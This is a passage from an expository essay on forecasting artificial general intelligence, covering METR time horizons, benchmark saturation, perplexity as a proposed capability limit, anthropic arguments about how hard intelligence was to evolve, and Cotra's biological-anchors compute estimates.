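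The current horizon is also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do almost all the tasks and few long ones were left to test it. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or longer, and METR used estimates for the rest. METR (2026) calculated in March that fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

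These errors would not change the dates in the table very much. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or five months at the 131-day rate. It matters more whether a doubling always represents the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI systems, using the results of 26 systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside this range, each doubling of human time added a roughly constant amount of difficulty. No task in the data took longer than 30 hours, so nobody can tell from it whether difficulty levels off again, or rises steeply, for tasks that take between a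 week and a year.

### The unknown endpoint

The largest uncertainty is how long a horizon general intelligence requires. A month may be enough, since people rarely work longer than that without feedback, but the requirement might also be a year, or the several years that a scientist can spend on one problem. METR (2026) warned in January that speculating about horizons of months or years is risky. All the tasks in its main set are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. An agent with a three-year horizon on self-contained tasks might be unable to run a three-year project, and few projects of that length are self-contained enough to measure such a horizon. One contributor to a forum discussion, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, expects that this will eventually make the original measure not worth maintaining, and many of its possible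 replacements would not use human hours.

Tasks can also take a long time for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems take a person 1,000 hours, but METR counts them as one-hour tasks because a thousand people could each do one. It assigns long times only to work in which each step depends on earlier results, such as finding faults in a complex system. To place a real job on this scale, a forecaster would have to work out how much of it can be divided up.

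The endpoint also depends on the kind of work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. General intelligence has to cover virtually any cognitive task, so the fields with the shortest horizons matter most. If the horizon in some necessary field were a thousandth of the horizon in software, that field would need about ten doublings to reach software's current horizon, which would take 3.6 years at the 131-day rate and 5.3 years at the 196-day rate. That is longer than software would take to get from 16 hours to a working year, and it assumes that the lagging field improves as fast as software does.

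A gap of this kind already exists between benchmarks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures on internal work at OpenAI and Google with time horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark results. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. These gaps equal a little over five doublings, or nearly two years at the 131-day rate. Some of the difference may come from the conversion, because Naam estimated the horizons from the Epoch index instead of using METR's direct measurements. But the conversion alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, and METR also found that agents do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the whole result.

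In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Progress in coding and mathematics owes much to reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own successful attempts, but developers find this method harder to use where they can't easily define success. If such fields need new methods, the trend in software is weak evidence of how long progress in those fields will take.

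Ord argues that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system could do the kinds of tasks in METR's set perfectly, however long they were. The system might still be unable to keep learning from experience, learn from few examples or come up with original ideas. Another system might do much harder tasks of the same kind with far less compute.

### Percentages

Percentages seem to avoid the problem of the endpoint because they stop at 100. Long Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of difficult questions from many academic disciplines, in January 2025, when the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The score rose by about three percentage points a month, and a straight line through the two results reaches 100% in the summer of 2027.

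Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would not, on its own, indicate artificial general intelligence. The questions have definite answers that a grader can check, so the exam can't test whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem or carry out a long project. They created the exam because leading models already scored above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. A forecaster who switched from MMLU to the new exam in January 2025 would have seen the remaining distance grow from less than 10 percentage points to 92, although the models had not changed.

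A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that their results no longer show which is better. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years of release. Saturation is good evidence of progress, and it has come sooner than many people expected. But test writers choose questions that are hard for the models of the day and still possible to grade. The hardest questions on a test therefore reflect what its writers could think of and check at the time, and someone can always write a new test on which the best models score lower.

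The share of AI research that AI systems do has a more meaningful upper limit. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at 26% for August. The figure covers 378 categories of task and relies on ratings by the company's own models. At 100%, AI would be doing all the research that improves AI, the condition that many forecasts of fast takeoff depend on. Sarma and colleagues suggest a share above 50% as one signal that planners should reconsider longer timelines.

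Even so, the remaining 74% does not measure how much work is left, because some tasks may take a few months to automate and others many years, and developers have good reason to automate the easy ones first. The list of tasks also changes. When AI makes experiments easier to run, researchers run more of them and spend more of their time choosing between ideas and checking results. The automated share can then stay the same, or fall, while the systems improve. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, observes that there is no agreed measure of research automation and that each leading developer reports different statistics.

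Equal increases in the share also have very different effects. Suppose AI does a fraction *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole job then goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. That is 1.35 times at 26%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%, so the last few percentage points add far more speed than the first ninety.

Anthropic's figures don't fit even this simple formula. Cotra reports that staff informally told METR that AI was making them about 12 times as productive, and calculates that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly that increase. A share of 26% could not produce such a gain if AI had no effect on the other 74%. The most likely explanation is that AI also speeds up the work that people still lead, which the share leaves out. Even a share of 100% would cover only AI research, much of which is programming and experiments with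 measurable results. A system could do all of that and still be a poor teacher or negotiator.

### Perplexity

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Such limits require a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p<sub>n</sub>* to the words that actually come next in a passage of *n* words, its perplexity is

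$$\left(\frac{1}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

Developers can use scaling laws to estimate in advance how much compute the next improvement in perplexity will take, which they can't do for exams or automation shares. Perplexity also never saturates suddenly, since a model can nearly always predict text a little better. But forecasters can't use it to measure the distance left, because nobody knows how low it can go. Perfect prediction is impossible because writers make choices that nothing earlier in the passage determines.

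Human performance doesn't provide an endpoint either. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small models of the time, which could not hold a sensible conversation for long. If matching people on this measure were enough, developers would have built general intelligence before 2022. A system that can do virtually any cognitive task must have a lower perplexity than people do, but nobody can calculate how much lower.

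Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, one of the physicists who first measured scaling laws for language models, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a laboratory could train a model on text very similar to the test passages, or withhold a better model's predictions. Kaplan also argued that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. That method can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Two models with the same perplexity may therefore differ greatly in ability, and a developer could make progress towards general intelligence without any change in perplexity.

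## What the evolution of intelligence shows about its difficulty

Evolution is the only process that has produced general intelligence starting from none. It had no plan, and worked by keeping random changes that helped animals leave more offspring. Engineers can plan, which suggests that they should be able to do the same. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft. He argued that designing something as good as what evolved can't be impossibly difficult, and thought that machines might match people by the next decade. The date was far too early, but the argument doesn't depend on it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence without miracles, and if evolution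 can do that, people can probably build human-level AI before long.

### The argument in four premises

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out a fuller version, which they call the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, then human-level machine intelligence is not extremely hard for engineers.
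4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably build it before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept that evolution produced human intelligence, and they are willing to grant that engineers will eventually build general intelligence if doing so isn't extremely hard. The claims left to examine are that intelligence was easy to evolve and that engineers would therefore find it manageable to build.

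"Hard" here refers to how rarely evolution produces human-level intelligence. If intelligence is not hard, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and most planets with life eventually produce a species as intelligent as ours. If it is hard, workable designs are rare and evolution finds one only by extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universe in which only 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life produces such a species.

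### Why our existence is weak evidence

People would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet whether that was likely or unlikely, because planets where it never evolved have nobody to notice. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, illustrated the mistake of ignoring this effect with a farmer whose barn is losing wheat to either mice or rats. The farmer sets a mousetrap and catches a mouse, which is little evidence against rats because a mousetrap could hardly have caught one.

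The same problem does not arise for most things that evolve. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins have sonar, but people could have evolved on a planet without it. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to see it here, so its presence is good evidence that evolving it is not extremely hard.

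Not everyone accepts that our existence is such weak evidence. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes Whitmire's argument that we should judge the evidence as if we did not yet have it. Before life began, Earth was like any other lifeless planet of its kind, so, on this view, life's later appearance is informative. This would be right if someone had picked Earth at random before anything lived here, but we study Earth because we live on it, and we could not have picked a planet where nothing evolved. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, similarly argues that selection effects of this kind are essentially irrelevant to estimating the risk of catastrophes. Even if Thomas is right, that argument concerns disasters that have not happened and does not settle how often evolution produces intelligence.

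### Two ways to reason about being an observer

Philosophers disagree about how to allow for the selection effect, and the two main approaches give opposite results here. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from some set of observers, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for theories in which many observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom use "SIA" to mean both assumptions together.

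They illustrate the difference with God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate numbered room. You know all this, and then discover that your room is one of the first ten.

| | Probability of heads before you see the number | Probability of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

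On SSA, heads and tails are equally likely until you see your number. Everyone has a low number if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people do if it landed tails, so seeing a low number makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. On SIA, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people, so seeing a low number makes the two equally likely.

The reasoning about the coin also applies to how hard intelligence is to evolve. Someone who uses SSA, and counts all evolved intelligent beings as observers, learns nothing about this from humans having evolved, since every such observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Someone who uses SIA should multiply the odds that intelligence evolves easily by about 10<sup>1000</sup>, because easy evolution would produce that many times more observers like us. Almost no evidence could outweigh this. Shulman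 and Bostrom calculate that even if the biological evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, someone who uses SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

Critics consider this kind of confidence the main drawback of SIA. They call it the problem of the presumptuous philosopher, who settles scientific questions by counting observers instead of looking at the evidence. SIA also implies that if you give any chance at all to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, you must become certain that you live in one. But it does not imply that intelligence is as easy as possible to evolve, because if intelligence usually evolved quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, and aliens might have settled here first.

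SSA avoids this presumption, but there is no agreed rule for choosing the set of observers. If the set in God's Coin Toss contains only people who know they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at 1/2. SSA also leads to the Doomsday argument. About 50 billion people were born before you. If you are a random sample from all the humans who will ever live, your chance of being born at this point in the sequence is one divided by the total number, so a future with ten times as many people becomes ten times less likely, relative to what you thought before. Many people find it hard to believe that they can learn this from their place in the order of human births.

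Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a compromise. They multiply the chance that someone with exactly your memories exists by the chance of being that person out of all the observers there are. More observers make it more likely that such a person exists, but less likely that a randomly chosen observer is that person, and the two effects cancel. If observers arise on each of *N* suitable planets with probability *p*, all that remains is the chance that at least one planet has any:

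$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

This probability is close to 1 whenever *p* is much larger than 1/*N*, so our existence is evidence only against theories on which probably no one would exist. Brewer and colleagues argue that the conclusions don't depend on which set of observers is chosen, provided the set is large enough for the question. They have to accept the Doomsday argument, but they consider its effect modest.

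By their formula, a success rate of 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup> is credible only if the universe has about 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. Nobody knows whether it does, because astronomers can see only part of the universe and the whole may be infinite. In an infinite universe, our existence would be no evidence against even the hardest case. Anyone who rejects SIA therefore needs other evidence to show that intelligence evolved easily.

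### Clever animals on separate branches

One source of such evidence is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently. Human observers must have intelligent ancestors, but they need not share their planet with intelligent octopuses. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), intelligence in other animals is therefore evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, just as sonar on Earth is evidence about how easily sonar evolves. If you initially think it equally likely that sonar exists on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers, finding it on Earth makes the 100% figure 100 times as likely as the 1% figure.

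The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Yet octopuses developed large brains, good memories and the ability to use tools. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus repeatedly fails to get at a lobster in a corked fishbowl, then returns and pulls out the cork. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Birds do some of their most difficult learning with brain parts that mammals lack, which suggests that they did not inherit the ability from an ancestor we share. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

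These cases make it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from a worm's nervous system to the brain of a crow. But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and nervous systems of this kind evolved only once, so the luck may have come earlier. The ancestor may also have had some less obvious trait that made intelligence easier to evolve. Eyes, for comparison, evolved separately in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

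It is also unclear whether evolution could have extended the kind of intelligence found in crows and octopuses to human level. Shulman and Bostrom compare it with chess programs, which beat people at chess using methods that don't carry over to much else. No other living species has reached human level, and Mussini's *Children of time* (2023) notes that estimates of how many civilisations exist elsewhere often treat human-like intelligence as a one-off, even on planets with complex brains. The lack of a second such species is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following it, as humans may have done by driving all the other hominids extinct. A civilisation would then usually be alone on its planet even if intelligence were easy to evolve. Convergent evolution therefore provides almost no evidence about how hard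 it is to get from the intelligence of crows or apes to that of people.

### What the timing suggests

Evolution took about 4.5 billion years to produce humans, and the Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable in a little over a billion more. The physicist Carter found it suspicious that these timescales are so similar. The pace of biology has no obvious connection with the lifetime of a star, so the typical time needed to evolve intelligence is probably either much shorter than a planet's habitable period or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared early, so Carter concluded that it is much longer. This would mean that most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves, making intelligence rare.

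This counts against very easy evolution, but the same model also limits how many lucky accidents there could have been. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the model with a burglar who has one hour to open five locks, one after another, by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost every burglar fails, but in one of the rare successes, the three hardest locks took 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. These times are nearly equal because a burglar who spent much longer on any of the three would have run out of time.

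A "hard step" is a change that evolution would need, on average, longer than the planet's habitable lifetime to make. If such a step has a tiny chance λ of occurring each year, its chance of occurring within *t* years is about λ*t*. For *n* steps that must happen in order, the chance is

$$\frac{\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n\,t^n}{n!}$$

Now consider only the planets that complete all the steps within the habitable lifetime *t<sub>h</sub>*. Dividing the formula by its value at *t<sub>h</sub>* gives the share of them that have finished by time *t*:

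$$\left(\frac{t}{t_h}\right)^n$$

The λs have disappeared, so we can use the date of our arrival to estimate how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were. On average, the last step comes *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the habitable lifetime. Humans arrived about 80% of the way through, which fits four steps best. With seven steps, Hanson found that only 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth. With a hundred steps, the figure is about one in three billion. If the model is right, human intelligence can't be the product of a long chain of very improbable accidents.

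Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, reduces the number further. Some steps changed the whole planet, and the next could not happen until the change was complete. For example, oxygen took about half a billion years to build up after bacteria first evolved the kind of photosynthesis that releases it. If such delays add up to Δ years, the average time of the last step becomes

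$$\frac{n\,t_h + \Delta}{n+1}$$

With a total delay of 1.5 billion years, two or three steps fit best. Watson's candidates for these steps are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, and the combination of traits that distinguishes humans from other animals.

*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) suggests that there may have been no hard steps. The early Earth had too little oxygen for humans and some of their necessary ancestors. If each stage followed fairly predictably once the environment allowed it, we arrived late because the planet took so long to become suitable. This would remove Carter's reason for thinking intelligence rare. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, but astronomers may be able to test it. Watson predicts that planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres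 like ours are very rare, whereas without hard steps they should be common wherever life has had enough time. Oxygen can also form without life, so convincing evidence that life produced it would include other gases, such as methane.

For AI, it matters most whether one of the hard steps came near the end. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. A contributor to the online discussion *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* suggests that the change from apes to humans was too quick to be a hard step. But the model is about the time before a step begins, not how long the change then takes. Watson sees no reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. If so, the wait was long enough for a hard step. If only apes could have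 made the change, the wait was short, and a hard step is much less likely.

The emergence of humans is also a popular candidate for a hard step. Carter proposed a "final breakthrough in cerebral development" as one of two hard steps, and all eight of the published lists that Mills and colleagues compare include the origin of *Homo sapiens* or something close to it. Since the model can't show how hard a step was, the appearance of general intelligence could have depended on a single enormous stroke of luck.

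### The cost of running evolution again

Engineers could in principle copy evolution by simulating a population of creatures and breeding the most intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take if the simulation had to match the history of animal brains. The world has about 10<sup>19</sup> insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10<sup>5</sup>, the total is 10<sup>24</sup>, which they raised to 10<sup>25</sup> to cover all other animals. They assumed a billion years of evolution, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, and a simulation that finishes in one year. The simulation would therefore have to run 10<sup>25</sup> neurons a billion times faster than real time.

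The computing power needed to simulate a neuron in real time depends on the level of detail. A simple model takes about 1,000 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), a more abstract one perhaps 1, and a very detailed one about 10<sup>10</sup>. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the total at 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOPS. The upper figure follows from these numbers, but the lower one appears to be a thousand times too small, since even one FLOPS per neuron comes to 10<sup>34</sup>. The most powerful supercomputer of the time ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, and a century at that rate would raise the supercomputer's figure only to about 10<sup>31</sup>.

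Engineers would not have to repeat all of evolution's work, much of which had nothing to do with intelligence. For instance, animals evolved defences against parasites, and the parasites evolved ways around them. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been fatal, and a cleverer brain was often not worth the extra food it needed. An engineer could select for intelligence directly and avoid much of this waste. Shulman and Bostrom say they do not know how much computing this would save, and that for all anyone knows it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The table applies these savings to the range with the corrected lower figure.

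| Savings | Computing power for a one-year run |
|---|---|
| None | 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOPS |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10<sup>29</sup> to 10<sup>39</sup> FLOPS |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>34</sup> FLOPS |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPS |

A supercomputer from 2012 might have been enough with the largest reductions in computation, but with the smallest, a century of progress at the old rate would reach only the bottom of the range. The estimate also leaves out the creatures' bodies and surroundings, which already existed in nature but would have to be simulated on a computer. Simulating them down to the molecules would take far too much computation, although Shulman and Bostrom think that a much simpler world, designed to reward reasoning, would probably work better anyway.

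The selection effect could raise the computing required far more. Cotra later used evolution's total computing as a cautious upper estimate of what AGI might require, and the online discussion gives a total of around 10<sup>45</sup> operations. But if evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in a million, a faithful simulation of one planet's evolution would almost certainly fail, and engineers would need about a million runs on average. If it succeeds on one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, the total for a single planet is useless as an upper limit. Convergent evolution reduces this problem somewhat, because engineers can start with artificial neurons and skip any luck that evolution needed to produce real ones, but it doesn't help if evolution was unlikely to get from apes to humans.

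### From evolution to engineers

Even if intelligence was easy for evolution, it might still be hard for engineers, who have far less time and work in a different way. Shulman and Bostrom stress that the third premise needs evidence about engineers, which can't be found in the history of life. They also point out that too much of this evidence would make the argument unnecessary. Someone confident that AI researchers could solve even problems extremely hard for evolution would expect them to succeed however intelligence had evolved.

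Shulman treats how hard something was for evolution as an upper limit on how hard it is for people, because people can plan, use theory and search deliberately. People have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, all of which are hard for evolution. But examples that point the other way are easy to find. Bacteria have survived and reproduced in the wild for more than three billion years, and nobody has built a robot that can do so. Engineers may well build one someday, but the early appearance of this ability in evolution was a poor guide to how soon they would.

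Moravec thought that the main obstacle was computing power, and again compared AI with flight, where even a shingle will fly with a strong enough engine. The unsigned *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) doubted this. It argued that the ideas of the time were not guaranteed to produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times as powerful, and that existing computers might be enough if programmed well. Evolution's success can't settle this disagreement, because it shows that a design exists but not which ideas engineers lack or how long they will take to find them. There is also no known way to convert the share of planets on which intelligence evolves into years of research.

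Today's AI systems are more direct evidence than evolution of how hard general intelligence is for engineers to build. They write programs and carry out research tasks, which no animal except humans can do, and their developers did not need the kind of luck that evolution may have had on Earth. However, these systems learned largely from text that people wrote. If evolution needed a stroke of luck to get from apes to humans, developers could use the results without needing that luck again. Their progress is therefore good evidence that engineers can avoid much of evolution's work, but weak evidence that this work was easy.

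Chalmers responded to Shulman and Bostrom in *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries. He was fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption (SIA), and he agreed that octopus intelligence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily and that the selection effect does not undermine this evidence. But he thought the doubts about the evolutionary argument were serious enough to give it only "a secondary role", behind the argument that engineers could eventually copy a human brain in software. When he predicted AI "before long", he meant within centuries.

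## Estimating difficulty by the computing power of brains

A human brain produces general intelligence with a limited amount of computing, and several forecasters have used that amount to estimate how powerful a computer would need to be to do the same. Computers have become faster at a fairly steady rate for decades, so forecasters can also estimate when a computer that powerful will exist.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated how much computing a program would need to do the job of the retina, the part of the nervous system scientists understood best, and scaled the figure up to 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second for the whole brain. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive at around the same time. Errors in the brain estimate seemed to matter little. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue by the AI safety researcher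 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an imaginary Moravec says that two tenfold errors in the same direction would move the date by only about seven years.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from its connections. He assumed that it has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection makes 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that human-level AI would arrive in 2023.

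Supercomputers reached Moravec's figure in 2008, two years early, but human-level AI did not follow. One explanation is that Moravec estimated the computing needed to run a mind and left out the computing needed to train one. Training a neural network takes far more computing than running it. Alexander notes that the medium-sized computers that could run GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would have needed tens or hundreds of years to train it.

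### Cotra's six anchors

The most detailed attempt to include training is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. TAI stands for transformative AI, by which Cotra meant, according to Epoch AI, a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs from AGI, though such a model would probably have to be about as intelligent as a person. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train one with the methods of 2020, given two to five years of work on the problem, and when somebody could afford it.

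Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain performs between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOPS. It has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses (the junctions between neurons), each passes on a signal roughly once a second, and each signal counts as about one operation. Cotra used 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS as a central figure and assumed that a machine would need ten times as much, partly because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's.

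The simplest way to estimate training compute from the brain's computing power is to treat childhood as the brain's training run. A person takes about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive, which at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS comes to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This "lifetime anchor" is only about ten times the compute DeepMind had already used for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra raised it a thousandfold, largely because machines learn from so much more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. She then gave less weight to amounts of compute that companies could already afford, since one of them would probably have trained such a valuable system if that much were enough. This raised the median to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

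The three neural network anchors start from the size of the model. A network of the 2020 kind that ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS would have about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Cotra estimated the compute for training it as

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the computing the model does to process one second of human experience. *P* is the number of parameters, and *KP*<sup>α</sup> is the number of examples the model has to learn from, with *K* and α based on theory and earlier training runs. *H*, the effective horizon length, is the number of seconds of experience it takes to find out whether an adjustment has made the model better or worse. (This is not the same as METR's time horizon.) *H* is about a second for a model guessing the next word, but could be years for one learning to run a company.

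Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty and used three ranges for it, with midpoints of 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. The shortest range gives a median of 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, corresponding to about 30 trillion examples.

For the genome anchor, she kept the brain-sized computing power but allowed only 7.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> parameters, one for each byte of the human genome, and a horizon of several years. She doubted that researchers could soon design such a network, because it would have to do millions of operations with each parameter at every step, while existing networks did between 1 and 100. The mouse genome is also about as long as ours, so by the same reasoning, a model a tenth the size of a mouse's brain that quickly learned new video games would have cost only about $2 million to train, and nobody had managed to make one.

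The evolution anchor is all the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Cotra treated the average ancestor as a tiny worm and estimated 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, well below the 10<sup>45</sup> that people sometimes quote.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
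| Genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None of these is enough | higher | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by judgement, and she acknowledged that they depend on intuitions that vary between people. The evolution anchor is ten trillion times the lifetime anchor.

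### From compute to dates

A dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2020. Training a model at the medium-horizon median would have cost 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> dollars, more than 3,000 times the world's annual economic output. Cotra expected three trends to make such training affordable. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. The budget for the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double about every two years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy.

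Cotra combined these trends with the weighted anchors. By her estimate, the chance that somebody could afford to train such a model was 10% by 2031, reached 50% in 2052 and was still just under 80% in 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

After 2025, the three trends multiply the effective compute available to a developer by about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a thousandfold difference in required compute takes 7.5 years to cover. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians differ by a factor of 10<sup>7</sup>, or nearly 18 years, and the lifetime and evolution medians by 10<sup>13</sup>, or 33 years. The gaps are wider in Cotra's model because growth slows once spending reaches its cap and chips and algorithms approach the limits she set. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reports that every anchor except evolution gives a 50% chance by 2060, while evolution does not reach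 50% until about 2090.

Changing the assumptions can make little difference to the model's median when the changes cancel out, but the model is much less stable when they don't. Alexander altered the weights, cut the maximum budget to a tenth, and made chips improve more slowly and algorithms faster. Some of these changes cancelled out, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) kept Cotra's anchors but replaced her trends with those expected by about 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. They expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years and the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years, which moved the median to about 2090.

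### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks such calculations fail however carefully people do them. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* divides the timing of AGI into three factors: how much computing power is available, how fast knowledge of algorithms and cognition grows, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of that knowledge. Moravec could read the first off a graph, and got it nearly right. The second is much harder to measure, and "we know almost nothing" about the third. If any one of them is unknown, the estimated date is unreliable.

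The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody predicts that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we can see that chips and neurons use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they will use computation in different ways too, and that comparing their computing power seems more reasonable only because we know less about how brains compute.

There are reasons to think a machine could use fewer operations than a brain. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so anything a person perceives at a glance must take no more than about 100 steps in sequence, with vast numbers of neurons working at once. A chip can do a billion steps a second in sequence. It can do parallel work one piece at a time, but a slow parallel machine often can't speed up work that has to happen in order. Yudkowsky adds that general intelligence evolved recently, so evolution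 has had little time to make it efficient.

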